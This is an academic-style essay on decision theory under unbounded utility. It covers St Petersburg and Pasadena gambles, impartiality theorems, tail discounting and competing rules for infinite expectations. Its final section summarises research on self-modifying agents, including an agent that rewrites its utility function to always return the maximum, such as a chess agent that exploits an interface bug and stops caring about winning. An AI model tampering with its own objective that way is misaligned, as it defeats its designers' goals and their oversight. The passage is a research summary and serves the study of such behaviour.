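But the theorem covers only a fixed population. If each person's utility is bounded, so is the sum for any given population. The sum becomes unbounded only if we let the population grow without limit and give every new person similar weight, which the theorem doesn't require. The theorem also assumes the axioms of expected utility, and one of them, continuity, rules out unbounded utility if it applies to every infinite gamble.

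### What impartial views must give up

Later arguments for utilitarianism rely on principles of impartiality instead. One of them, *Anteriority*, is the principle that two options are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing under both, and the same chance of each level of welfare if they exist. Goodsell (2020) shows in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* that Anteriority conflicts with stochastic dominance.

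In his example, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, on toss n, and then presses either a red or a blue button with equal probability. Saturn's representative has arranged for the blue button to create 2ⁿ people on Saturn. An agent must now choose which of the buttons will also create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. Suppose that all of these people would be happy. The probabilities for the total number created are:

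| People created | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses red | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Agent chooses blue | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

The choice doesn't affect any possible person's chance of existing, so by Anteriority the options are equally good. But red gives a half chance of two happy people while blue gives a half chance of none, and the other probabilities are the same. If two more happy people make the world better and it doesn't matter who they are, red is better by stochastic dominance.

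Goodsell concludes that we must reject Anteriority. His proof doesn't assume that value is unbounded, so bounding utility doesn't avoid this conclusion. An agent with utility N/(N + 10¹⁰) violates Anteriority even in much simpler cases. Suppose one gamble uses a fair coin to decide which one of Ann and Bob will exist, and another uses it to decide whether both or neither will. Each person has a half chance of existing under either gamble, but the agent prefers the first gamble because a second person adds slightly less utility than the first. A total utilitarian who ranks options by the expected sum of welfare violates Anteriority only when some expectation isn't finite.

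Goodsell also gives a case with a fixed population, using the same numbers as the three gambles with the nickel and the dime. In the first option, Ann and Bob each have a welfare of 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. In the second, a further coin toss decides who has 2ⁿ⁺¹ and who has 2. Each person's chances are the same in both options. But their total welfare is 2ⁿ⁺¹ in the first and 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 in the second, so a total utilitarian must prefer the second. A limit on how good a single life can be would remove the conflict in this case.

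Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, proves a related result about three principles:

- Stochastic dominance.
- *Separability*: if two options differ only in what happens nearby, what happens far away makes no difference to which is better.
- *Compensation*: we can always make up for a loss nearby with a large enough gain far away, and the other way round.

Any impartial view satisfies Compensation, because moving everyone to a distant place without changing their welfare makes the world neither better nor worse. So an impartial view must give up either stochastic dominance or Separability.

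A total utilitarian faces this problem if Ann is nearby and Bob is in a distant galaxy. If we change only Ann's welfare in the first option to what it is in the second, her chances of each welfare level stay the same. By stochastic dominance, the change would make things no better or worse if Bob didn't exist, and by Separability the same is true given that he does. The same reasoning applies when we then change Bob's welfare. The second option must therefore be exactly as good as the first, even though its total welfare is higher by 2 in every state.

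These theorems weaken the claim that impartiality favours unbounded utility. Someone who defends total utilitarianism by appealing to Anteriority or Separability must restrict those principles to keep them consistent. But the restricted versions may still be enough to argue against a bound, since an agent with bounded utility can violate them when there are only two possible people.

### What a bound costs in finite cases

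The cost of a bound shows up in choices with only a few possible outcomes. Suppose an agent's utility for saving N lives is N/(N + 10¹⁰). It must choose between saving 10⁹ lives for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10¹⁵:

- The certain option has a utility of 10⁹/(1.1 × 10¹⁰), or about 0.091.
- The gamble has an expected utility of just under 0.001.

The agent chooses the certain option, although the gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives on average. Raising the prize wouldn't change its choice, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving any number of lives has an expected utility below 0.001. The agent would even choose to save about 10 million lives for certain over taking the gamble, which saves 10¹² on average.

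Ord has this kind of case in mind when he complains that a bound makes us change our values "even in finite cases". We adopted the bound to deal with infinite gambles, but it also conflicts with total utilitarianism about a gamble with two outcomes. The commenter would reply that the agent still considers 10¹⁵ lives better than 10⁹, and that the bound reflects its attitude to risk. That interpretation is consistent, but it doesn't make the choice any easier to defend to someone who thinks the expected number of lives saved is what matters.

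For everyday numbers of lives, the bound makes almost no difference. Saving 2,000 lives is worth twice as much as saving 1,000, to within about one part in ten million. Replacing 10¹⁰ in the formula with 10²⁰ would keep value nearly proportional to lives saved for larger numbers too, and the agent would then take the gamble. But saving one life would be worth only about 10⁻²⁰, so the agent would let someone die for a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of saving an astronomical number. With the original formula, it would do so for a one-in-a-billion chance. Raising the number in the formula makes the agent more willing to gamble for large numbers of lives, but also easier to mug.

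Intuition isn't much help in choosing a bound. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* reports that when its author imagines better and better utopias, they seem to approach an optimum, whereas someone who wanted only paper clips could always imagine adding more. Russell and Isaacs distrust intuitions about large numbers, citing an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than others would to save 2,000. Our values may seem bounded only because we fail to imagine the difference between such numbers.

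They find some unbounded preferences reasonable, including those of Methuselah in an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Methuselah says he would give up a sure dollar for any nonzero chance of extra life, provided the number of extra years was large enough. They also quote McGee's objection that if utility is bounded, we should give up a thousand years of happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided those years start far enough in the future.

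Russell and Isaacs note that McGee assumes the bar adds the same utility whatever happens later. An agent can avoid his conclusion by making its utility a bounded function of total lifetime happiness. The thousand years then add more utility than the bar whenever they start, but the agent still can't have Methuselah's preferences.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that every way of ranking gambles has a serious drawback. In their example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then that one for a ticket that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by 10 and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket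 offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but with a probability of less than one in 10²¹.

There are three possible responses:

- A *reckless* theory accepts that for any prize and any positive probability, however tiny, that probability of some larger finite prize is better than the first prize for certain.
- A *timid* theory says that at some point even a tiny reduction in probability is too much, however large the new prize.
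- A non-transitive theory says that each ticket is better than the one before, but denies that the last is better than the first.

An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless exactly when its utility has no upper bound, and timid otherwise. An agent that values y years at y/(y + 10¹⁰) would accept the first 13 exchanges and refuse the next. It would then have a 98.7% chance of living for another ten trillion years, so stopping there does not seem foolish.

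Other cases are worse for timid theories. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 lives if a raffle ticket wins, and the ticket has a 10% chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas consider a series of changes to the machine. The first makes it save 10,000 lives, but adds a 1% chance that it fails and saves only 999. Each later change multiplies the number of lives by 10 again and reduces the number saved after a failure by one.

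Every change seems an improvement. But after a thousand of them, the machine saves nobody if it fails, leaving a 9.9% chance of saving an enormous number instead of a 10% chance of saving 1,000. A sufficiently timid theory must reject one of the changes. With the formula N/(N + 10¹⁰), it does so when the machine is due to save about 10²² lives. The agent would refuse to raise that number to 10²³ because of a 1% risk that one fewer person will be saved.

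Beckstead and Thomas find a lower bound even harder to accept than an upper one. Suppose 10¹⁰ people suffering for a year is already close to the worst an outcome can be. An agent might then accept a gamble in which 10⁸⁰ people suffer instead of 10¹⁰ if a coin lands heads, in exchange for one person having two enjoyable days instead of one if it lands tails. But the original mugging threatens suffering, so an agent needs a lower bound to resist it.

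They also object that a bound makes the agent's choices depend on remote places and times. It would be absurd to say that ending extreme poverty has little value because things are already going very well in other galaxies. Suppose the formula N/(N + 10¹⁰) counts every happy life in the universe. The agent that chose 10⁹ lives over a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10¹⁵ would change its mind if it learned that ten trillion happy people already lived elsewhere, because the gamble would then be worth about ten times as much to it as the certain option.

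Russell doesn't find this argument persuasive. His theorem shows that an impartial agent with unbounded utility must also let distant events affect its choices or violate stochastic dominance. Goodsell makes a similar point about the two planets, where what Saturn's representative did determines which button the agent should choose. Still, the bounded agent's dependence on distant facts is harder to dismiss, since it arises in a choice between two finite gambles.

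Reckless theories have problems too. They lead to the conflicts in the previous section, and they rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that if an agent is unsure which theory of value is right and combines the theories by expected utility, any confidence in a reckless theory makes the agent reckless. So even a designer who was 99% sure that value is bounded would need a reason not to weigh the remaining 1% in the usual way.

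A bound seems better for an agent that must be able to rank every gamble, because it is the only one of these options that avoids contradiction and keeps transitivity. The case for a bound is much weaker if the agent can leave some gambles unranked. It then depends on whether the choices a bound distorts are more common or more important than the ones it makes possible.

### Infinite values without unbounded ones

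Russell and Isaacs show that an agent can obey Countable Independence without having bounded real-valued utility. Countable Independence requires *Limitedness*, which rules out any infinite sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some fixed baseline.

"Twice as good" can be defined without assuming a utility function. For example, with staying at home as the baseline, a trip to the aquarium is at least twice as good as a trip to the park if a half chance of the aquarium, and otherwise staying at home, is at least as good as the park for certain. The aquarium is infinitely better if a 1/n chance of it, and otherwise staying at home, is better than the park for certain, however large n is.

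Maggie considers the aquarium infinitely better than the park. She compares two gambles first by their chance of the aquarium, and looks at the chance of the park only to break ties. No real-valued utility function can represent her preferences, because the aquarium would have to be worth more than any multiple of the park. But she satisfies Limitedness, because she can double a chance of the park only until it reaches 1, then switch to a chance of the aquarium and double that only until it reaches 1.

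She also satisfies Countable Independence. Suppose each gamble in one infinite list is at least as good for her as the corresponding gamble in another. Then each gamble in the first list gives at least as high a chance of the aquarium as its counterpart, and a mixture of the first list gives at least as high a chance as the corresponding mixture of the second. If any gamble in the first list gives a higher chance than its counterpart, the first mixture is better. If the chances are all equal, the same reasoning applies to the park.

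More generally, each outcome can have a sequence of bounded utilities instead of a single number. The agent calculates the expected utility at each position in the sequence and compares gambles at the first position where they differ. Russell and Isaacs report that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies Countable Independence if and only if it can be represented this way, provided the sequences can be long enough. An agent can care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on forever. But it cannot care infinitely more about each day's happiness than the previous day's, because that would create an endless sequence of ever more important goods.

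Bounded real utility is therefore sufficient but not necessary for Countable Independence. This doesn't help Methuselah or a total utilitarian much, since extra years and extra lives don't come in grades that differ infinitely in value, and a sequence of utilities can't represent their preferences. Limitedness also doesn't protect an agent from Pascal's original wager. Maggie, for example, would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for a one-in-a-trillion chance of going to the aquarium.

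Countable Independence assumes that probabilities are countably additive, and bounding utility does not make them so. In the mixed lottery, a coin selects either de Finetti's lottery or an ordinary one. Suppose the agent can choose between 0.4 units for certain and a bet worth 1 unit if the coin selected de Finetti's lottery and 0 otherwise. The agent prefers the bet, which has an expected utility of 0.5. But given any winning ticket, it would be sure that the coin had selected the ordinary lottery, and would prefer the 0.4 units. Each ticket has a positive probability of winning, so the agent violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle, even though every utility in the example lies between 0 and 1.

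## How can an agent choose when expected utility is infinite or undefined?

An agent with unbounded utility still has to choose between gambles that have no finite expected utility, and some of these choices look easy. Four of them make a useful test:

- *Same coin plus 1*: a St Petersburg gamble, or the same gamble with 1 unit added to every prize.
- *Half chance*: a St Petersburg gamble, or a ticket that pays the same prize if one further toss lands heads and nothing if it lands tails.
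- *Different coin plus 1*: a St Petersburg gamble, or one on a separate coin with 1 unit added to every prize.
- *Pasadena plus 1*: the Pasadena game, whose expected gains and losses are both infinite, or the same game with 1 unit added to every payoff.

Intuitively, the agent should take the extra unit whenever it can and should prefer the full gamble to the half chance. The judgment about different coins is the least secure, because Lin made her wasted trip to Long Beach on the basis of a similar preference. Expected utility alone supports none of these judgments, since it ranks the St Petersburg options equally and is undefined for the Pasadena game.

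### Averaging the difference

Mark Colyvan's *relative expectation*, which he proposed in 2008, compares two options state by state. If state i has probability pᵢ, and the options X and Y yield utilities xᵢ and yᵢ there, the agent calculates

p₁(x₁ − y₁) + p₂(x₂ − y₂) + …

and prefers X if the total is positive. When both options have finite expected utilities, this is just the difference between them. But the total can exist when the separate expectations don't. Adding 1 unit to a gamble on the same coin makes a difference of 1 in every state, so the total is 1 for the St Petersburg gamble and for the Pasadena game. In the half-chance case, the difference is 0 if the further toss lands heads and the whole prize if it lands tails, so the full gamble is infinitely better.

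When the two gambles use separate coins, Colyvan's rule can't rank them, because either can end up far ahead of the other and the expected lead is infinite in both directions. It can't even rank two St Petersburg tickets on different coins as equally good. The rule is therefore incomplete, and whether it can compare two tickets depends on whether they use the same coin.

We could fill this gap by adding Stochastic Equivalence, the principle that gambles with the same chances are equally good. The agent would then rank the sweetened ticket above an unsweetened ticket on the same coin, which is as good as the original, and so above the original too. Stochastic Equivalence conflicts with the stronger principle of Addition Invariance, but not with Colyvan's rule. If we cap the gains and losses of two gambles with the same chances at the same limit, the capped gambles have equal expected utilities,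 so their average difference is 0. As the limit rises, this average approaches the relative expectation whenever one exists, so the relative expectation must also be 0.

### An anthropic argument that the problem never arises

Randall McCutcheon refines a version of Colyvan's rule in *How to Co-exist with Nonexistent Expectations*, but he also argues that undefined expectations never occur. He assumes that there is a limit to how much utility anyone can gain in a fixed time, and that the agent gives positive probability to a theory on which the expected utilities of all possible gambles lie within a fixed bound. An agent who then uses anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from an observer's place among all observers, becomes certain that no gamble has an undefined expectation.

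Lifespans provide an example of this kind of argument. On hypothesis A, a life lasts 2ⁿ years with probability 1/2ⁿ. On hypothesis B, every life lasts 100 years. The expected length of a life under A is infinite, but on average only about 11 of its years come before the age of 1,000. As the population grows, the share of all years lived that come before that age tends to 0. If an agent reasons as if its present moment were a random draw from all the moments anyone ever lives, then under A it should give probability 0 to being younger than 1,000. If it learns that it is 40, it must reject A, however likely A seemed before.

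The assumption about random draws is controversial. Some philosophers also give more weight to hypotheses with more observers, which would cancel the effect. In the lifespan version, hypothesis A also gives probability 0 to every particular age, although the agent is certain to have some age, as in de Finetti's lottery. Before checking its age, the agent knows that it will reject A whatever age it finds. Someone who requires countable additivity therefore can't use this argument to get rid of infinite expectations.

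### Long-run averages

Kenny Easwaran suggested in 2008 that the value of a single play should match what the agent would get on average from many plays. Let Aₙ be the average payoff over n independent plays. A gamble has *weak expectation* w if, for every positive ε,

the probability that Aₙ is within ε of w approaches 1 as n grows.

The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of about 0.69, the total we get by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the products in the order of the tosses. This order also goes from the smallest payoffs to the largest in magnitude. In n plays, payoffs much larger than n are unlikely to occur, and the smaller ones average out. So there is a reason to add the terms in order of payoff size, even if the order of the tosses has no special status. The sweetened game has a weak expectation of about 1.69, so it is better.

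The St Petersburg gamble has no weak expectation because its average payoff keeps growing with the number of plays, from typically around 20 units after a million plays to 30 after a billion. The agent could instead take the weak expectation of the difference between two gambles. This settles the same-coin and half-chance cases, but it doesn't help when the gambles use different coins, because a few enormous prizes from either gamble can dominate the average however often the agent plays.

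Easwaran's method also depends on what "in the long run" means. If the agent fixes a large number of plays in advance, the average Pasadena payoff will probably be close to 0.69. But in an endless series of plays, the running average is certain to keep making arbitrarily large swings. And an agent that will play only once may see no reason to care about either average.

### Comparing the chances of each outcome

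Stochastic dominance handles all four test cases without calculating expected utilities. It ranks X above Y if, for every outcome, X has at least as high a chance as Y of yielding something better, and for some outcomes a higher chance. For example, the full St Petersburg gamble has a 1 in 64 chance of paying more than 100 units, while a half chance of playing it has only a 1 in 128 chance. The coin makes no difference because the comparison uses only the probabilities.

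But it is very weak as a complete decision rule. It can't rank the St Petersburg gamble above a sure 3 units, because half the time the gamble pays only 2. It also can't justify adding the egg, because adding it might yield 0 and the small omelet never does.

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Christian Tarsney argues that stochastic dominance can settle many more choices when an agent is uncertain about how much other value there is. Suppose the cook's utility is added to an independent background amount, which is equally likely to be above or below some middle value and is more than x units away from it with probability e^(−x/20). Adding the egg then stochastically dominates leaving it out, because it gives the total a better chance of exceeding any given level. For example, the total has a 57% chance of being more than 6 units above the middle value if she adds the egg, and a 50% chance if she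 doesn't.

This doesn't extend to tiny probabilities of enormous prizes. With the same background, a sure unit raises the chance of exceeding the middle value by about 2.4 percentage points. A one-in-a-million chance of a prize can't raise it by more than one in a million, however large the prize is. Dominance therefore permits the agent to take the sure unit, but it also permits the gamble, so it doesn't settle which to choose.

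### Goodsell's theory

Goodsell's "Decision Theory with Unbounded utility" (DTU) combines stochastic dominance with completeness, transitivity and Savage's sure-thing principle. It gives up the Countable Sure Thing Principle. DTU has the intuitive implication in all four test cases. It also ranks the St Petersburg gamble above any finite sum, because the gamble dominates a cut-off version of itself that is worth more than that sum.

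The sure-thing principle also lets the agent make ordinary decisions when there is a remote chance of something with infinite expected utility. Hájek and Smithson give the example of someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food while a meteorite might strike. Goodsell adds that the meteorite might send everyone to heaven for a St Petersburg number of days, which gives both meals infinite expected utility. The strike is equally likely whichever meal the person orders, so they can ignore it and choose the food they prefer. But if one meal made the strike even slightly more likely, that difference would outweigh any preference between the foods.

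To prove that the theory is consistent, Goodsell constructs a ranking that satisfies its axioms. Luc Lauwers had used a similar approach for weaker theories.

1. Choose a limit t. Replace every utility above t with t, and every utility below −t with −t. The resulting gamble always has a finite expected utility.
2. Rank X at least as high as Y if X's limited expectation is at least as high as Y's for every t beyond some point. With a limit of 1,024, the St Petersburg gamble is worth 11 units, the sweetened one about 11.998 and the half chance 5.5. Higher limits don't change the order.
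3. Check the axioms. For a gamble with finitely many outcomes, a high enough limit changes nothing, so the ranking agrees with expected utility. The limited expectation of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts' limited expectations, which gives the sure-thing principle. If one gamble stochastically dominates another, its limited expectation is higher for every t above some point.
4. Complete the ranking. Two gambles might keep overtaking each other as t rises. An *ultrafilter* settles these cases by counting some sets of limits as large. It counts exactly one of every set and its complement, never counts a set with a highest limit, and treats the overlap of two large sets as large. The agent then ranks X at least as high as Y if this holds for a large set of limits.

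Nobody can write down such an ultrafilter, since the proof that one exists relies on a form of the axiom of choice. The completed ranking shows that the axioms don't contradict each other, but no agent could compute it in every case.

The ranking also makes comparisons that the axioms don't require. Suppose a gamble pays n units with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its expected utility is 2, but its limited expectation is always slightly lower, so this ranking places it below a sure 2 units. Goodsell can recover ordinary expected utility by treating differences that shrink to zero as ties. He can also use different limits for gains and losses without violating any axiom. Consider the win-or-lose St Petersburg gamble, in which the agent is equally likely to win or lose each stake. It is worse than every sure outcome if the ceiling is t and the floor is −t², but better than every sure outcome if the ceiling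 is t² and the floor is −t, so the axioms alone don't tell the agent whether to accept it.

Goodsell considers adding symmetry principles. *Scale Invariance* means that multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change which gamble is better. *Reflection Anti-Invariance* means that swapping gains and losses reverses the ranking of gambles. Since the win-or-lose gamble has the same probabilities after this swap, it must be exactly as good as 0.

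These principles also determine the value of the alternating St Petersburg gamble, A, which pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on. After one toss, A gives an even chance of −2 or a fresh copy of A with every payoff multiplied by −2. If A were better than −1/2, that copy would be worse than 1. A would then be worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2, contradicting the assumption. The same reasoning shows that A can't be worse than −1/2. So if the ranking is complete, A is worth exactly −1/2, halfway between −1 and 0, the two values that the partial sums of its expected value alternate between.

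Goodsell proves that all these principles are consistent with his theory, but not that an agent must accept them. Scale Invariance seems natural because the unit of utility is arbitrary, but it fails in all the complete rankings he constructs by limiting utilities and using an ultrafilter. He needs a different construction to satisfy it.

### Infinite numbers as values

An agent could instead give infinite gambles infinite values that are fine-grained enough to distinguish them. In *Surreal Decisions* (2018), Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio do this with John Conway's *surreal numbers*, in which an infinite number ω is smaller than ω + 1 and twice as large as ω/2. They apply their theory mainly to Pascal's wager. If heaven has an infinite surreal value, a half chance of it is worth half as much, so the agent should prefer certain heaven. Their theory drops the continuity axiom, because even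 a very small chance of heaven may outweigh any finite good.

A surreal value for the St Petersburg gamble would make the test cases easy in the same way. But surreal arithmetic doesn't determine that value, because the usual way of adding infinitely many terms doesn't work for surreal numbers.

Ord uses *hyperreal numbers*, which do have a method for infinite sums. Infinite sequences of real numbers represent the hyperreals, and two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree on a large set of positions, where an ultrafilter again determines which sets are large. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents ω. To add infinitely many terms, the agent takes the hyperreal represented by the sequence of running totals.

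Ord adds the St Petersburg prizes, weighted by their probabilities, by going through the possible utilities 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, which gives log₂ω, rounded down. Adding one toss at a time would give ω, which is much larger. So the value depends on the order, although Ord's order at least applies to any gamble with whole-number utilities.

His method can go wrong even in the same-coin case. At a utility limit of 8, the ordinary gamble's prizes of 2, 4 and 8 contribute a total of 3. The sweetened gamble's prizes of 3 and 5 contribute only 2.75, because its next prize is 9, which exceeds the limit. The ordinary gamble is ahead at every power of 2 and behind at all other limits from 3 upwards. An ultrafilter that counts the powers of 2 as a large set therefore ranks the sweetened gamble below the ordinary one, which violates statewise dominance.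 Goodsell avoids this by reducing the prize of 9 to 8 instead of leaving it out.

Ord recognises that shifting or stretching the utilities can cause trouble, and suggests ordering the states from worst to best and adding up their utilities in that order. An extra unit in every state then adds one unit minus an infinitesimal. The half chance is still worth less than the full gamble, but not exactly half as much. If the sum stops when a probability of 1/ω remains, as it does under Ord's general rule, the half chance is worth half a unit less than half the full gamble's value.

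### The Extended Outcome Principle

A more basic challenge to these theories is the argument that no sure outcome can be exactly as good as the St Petersburg gamble. Russell and Isaacs state the underlying assumption as the *Extended Outcome Principle*. According to this principle, we can add new outcomes to fill any gaps, and extend the agent's preferences to them, so that every gamble is exactly as good as some outcome. The extended preferences must still satisfy statewise dominance and Independence for finite mixtures.

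An agent like Lin can't satisfy this, because any added outcome is either worse than the St Petersburg gamble or better than everything the gamble could pay. Russell and Isaacs prove that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies the Extended Outcome Principle exactly when it satisfies Countable Independence, so adding a richer set of numbers can't make unbounded real utility satisfy either principle.

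Chen and Rubio want to preserve dominance, so their best response is to leave the St Petersburg gamble without a surreal value. They would then have to drop the assumption that every gamble has such a value, and they couldn't use their theory to settle the test cases.

Ord considers denying that a sure outcome can be worth a "lesser infinity" like log₂ω. The gamble would then be better than every finite outcome and worse than every infinite one. But his theory also assigns lesser infinite values to some endless futures, so he is inclined to reject the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

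This concession is larger than it may seem, because the agent can end up strictly preferring an option that is worse in every state. Imagine an endless life with one good day on day 4, another on day 16, another on day 64, and so on. Ord's method assigns this life a value of log₄ω, rounded down, which is about half the value of a St Petersburg gamble that pays in good days. The agent should therefore prefer the gamble, even though it is certain to yield only finitely many good days and the endless life contains infinitely many.

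Goodsell's complete ranking also corresponds to hyperreal numbers, since each gamble has a sequence of limited expectations. He avoids the problem by assuming that every outcome has a real-valued utility, so no sure outcome has an infinite value to compare with the gambles. The hyperreals only help to order the gambles.

### Prices for unbounded quantities

De Finetti treated an agent's expectation for a quantity, which he called a *prevision*, as the price at which the agent is willing either to buy or to sell it. Previsions are coherent if no finite combination of these trades guarantees a loss of at least some fixed amount. He developed this theory mainly for bounded quantities. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2013) extends it to quantities like the St Petersburg prize, for which no finite price is coherent.

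An agent can treat an infinite prevision as a one-sided offer, buying the quantity at any finite price but refusing to sell it at any. If the prevision is minus infinity, the agent will sell at any finite price but won't buy at any. It never has to pay an infinite amount, and coherence still means that finitely many acceptable trades can't produce a sure loss.

Probabilities alone often don't determine these prices. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, the number k comes up with probability 1/2ᵏ and a ticket pays k units, so its ordinary expected utility is 2. A price of 1.5 is incoherent because it exposes the agent to a sure loss. The agent would sell the ticket for 1.5 and buy separate bets that pay k if k comes up, for each k from 1 to 5. These bets cost about 1.78 in total at their fair prices and never pay more than the agent owes on the ticket, so the agent loses at least 0.28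 whatever happens.

But a price of 4 is coherent, as is any other price from 2 upwards, including infinity. If the agent buys the ticket for 4, nobody can guarantee it a loss with finitely many bets, because the ticket might pay more than the agent could lose on those bets. Cassese's agents had the same freedom to add a "bubble" to the value of an unbounded gamble.

Schervish and colleagues therefore start from expectations of whole quantities, using a finitely additive version of the Daniell integral, instead of building them from the probabilities of events. They generalise de Finetti's theorem that an agent can extend its coherent previsions to any larger collection of quantities. They also show that de Finetti's other standard of coherence, under which no rival forecasts are certain to score better by some fixed amount, still agrees with the betting standard.

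To choose between two infinite gambles, an agent can ask what it would pay to exchange one for the other. If both gambles depend on the same coin tosses and one always pays 1 unit more, the exchange is worth exactly 1. If they are St Petersburg gambles on different coins, the difference between their payoffs has no upper or lower limit, and coherence permits any price. The agent can still complete its preferences, but the theory doesn't determine which completion it should choose.

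The table shows which approaches give the intuitive verdicts. The row for previsions uses the price of an exchange.

| Approach | Same coin plus 1 | Half chance | Different coin plus 1 | Pasadena plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Tie | Tie | Tie | No verdict |
| Relative expectation | Yes | Yes | No verdict | Yes |
| Weak expectation of each gamble | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Yes |
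| Stochastic dominance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goodsell's theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ord, by utility level | Depends on ultrafilter | Yes | Depends on ultrafilter | Yes |
| Ord, from worst state to best | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infinite previsions | Yes | Yes | Any price allowed | Yes |

No approach that passes every test gives an agent a usable answer to every choice. Goodsell's theory comes closest to what an agent with unbounded utility needs, because it keeps dominance and the ordinary sure-thing principle. Its main practical drawback is recklessness, since any increase in the chance of a genuine St Petersburg gamble, however tiny, outweighs every finite benefit.

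### Ignoring very small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suspected that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends a modern version, and Nicholas J. J. Smith argues that rational decisions can't require infinite precision. Smith thinks every gamble has some positive probability below which the agent may ignore an outcome.

The naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Only the first 13 St Petersburg prizes then count, so the gamble is worth 13 units. The sweetened version is worth about 14, and a half chance at the original gamble is worth 6. The Pasadena game is worth about 0.73, and adding a unit raises this to about 1.73. The threshold gives the right answer in all four tests using only finite sums, and the agent no longer has to pursue remote chances of enormous prizes.

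But ignoring very unlikely outcomes violates statewise dominance. Doubling the prize for 20 tosses makes the gamble better in one possible case and never worse, yet the agent is indifferent. Ignoring such outcomes also violates Independence, as Petra Kosonen argues in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*. Suppose the agent prefers a 1 in 6,000 chance of a million units to a sure unit. If a coin toss first decides whether it gets anything, the chance of a million falls to 1 in 12,000. The agent ignores that chance and prefers the even chance of a single unit, so it will pay a little before the toss to switch. If it wins the toss, it will pay again to switch back. Whichever way the coin lands, it would have done better by refusing to trade.

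The most common objection is that the gamble's value depends on how the agent groups outcomes. If the agent lists each number of tosses separately, every outcome after the 13th has a probability below Buffon's threshold, so the agent ignores those outcomes and values the gamble at 13 units. But it could instead treat "14 or more tosses" as one outcome, with a probability of 1 in 8,192, which is above the threshold. The agent can't ignore that outcome, and its infinite expected utility makes the gamble worth more than any finite amount. If the agent describes outcomes in finer detail, such as by adding which of 20,000 grains of sand is nearest to the coin, every outcome may fall below the threshold, and the agent would then ignore them all.

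Kosonen discusses a version called *tail discounting* that avoids this. The agent arranges the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed amount of probability at each end. Irrelevant details no longer affect the gamble's value, because they don't change the order of the outcomes or the total probability at each level of utility. With Buffon's threshold at both ends, the St Petersburg gamble is worth about 13.4 units however the agent describes it.

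The agent still has to decide how to group its choices. Suppose each car journey carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash in which a seat belt would save the driver's life. A driver who applies Buffon's threshold to one journey at a time has no reason to wear a seat belt. Over a lifetime of 50,000 journeys, the chance of at least one such crash is about 39%, so a driver who applies the threshold to the whole lifetime should always wear one.

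## Should a capable agent revisit its choice of framework, and by what standard?

An agent with bounded utility makes some odd choices between finite gambles, while an agent with unbounded utility has to leave some infinite gambles unranked or rank them strangely. The commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* suggested that an AI might eventually want to reconsider whether probability and utility are the best framework. To do that, it would need a standard for comparing frameworks, and using expected utility as that standard would assume part of the answer.

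### Description, preferences and rules for acting

An agent could revise the mathematical description of its preferences, the preferences themselves, or its rule for acting on them. When the cook multiplies her utilities by 5 and adds 100, she revises only the description, because she still prefers the same gambles. An agent that replaces a utility of N for saving N lives with N/(N + 10¹⁰) revises its preferences too. It ranks guaranteed outcomes as before, but it now prefers different gambles.

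A rule for acting connects preferences to choices. One agent might make a new decision at every step, while another with the same preferences chooses a plan and sticks to it. Lin could have made her trade by following a plan, even though she would still have preferred to keep her ticket when she was on the doorstep.

Bounding utility changes an agent's existing preferences only if they conflict with the bound. An agent with no settled view about gambles with astronomical stakes gains one by adopting a bounded function, but an agent that was sure the trillionth life mattered as much as the first has to give up that view.

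### How an agent scores its own framework

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can rewrite themselves. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also the policy that will choose its next action. A policy is any rule that turns the agent's history into an action, so replacing expected utility with another decision rule counts as a change of policy. The agent could evaluate such changes in three ways:

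- It could judge the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It then does best by giving itself a function that always returns the maximum. In their example, a chess-playing agent does this through a bug in its text interface and no longer cares about winning.
- It could judge the future by its present utility function, but assume that its present policy will keep making the choices. It is then indifferent between modifications and may damage itself by accident.
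- It could judge the future by its present utility function and correctly predict how its modified self will choose. Everitt and colleagues prove that this agent makes only harmless changes, after which it still chooses optimally by its original utility function.

The last result holds because every observation has a positive probability in this model. If a new policy would choose worse after some observation, adopting it would lower expected utility, so an optimal agent won't adopt it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) has an earlier result of this kind for agents that modify themselves only if they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to break ties in any way.

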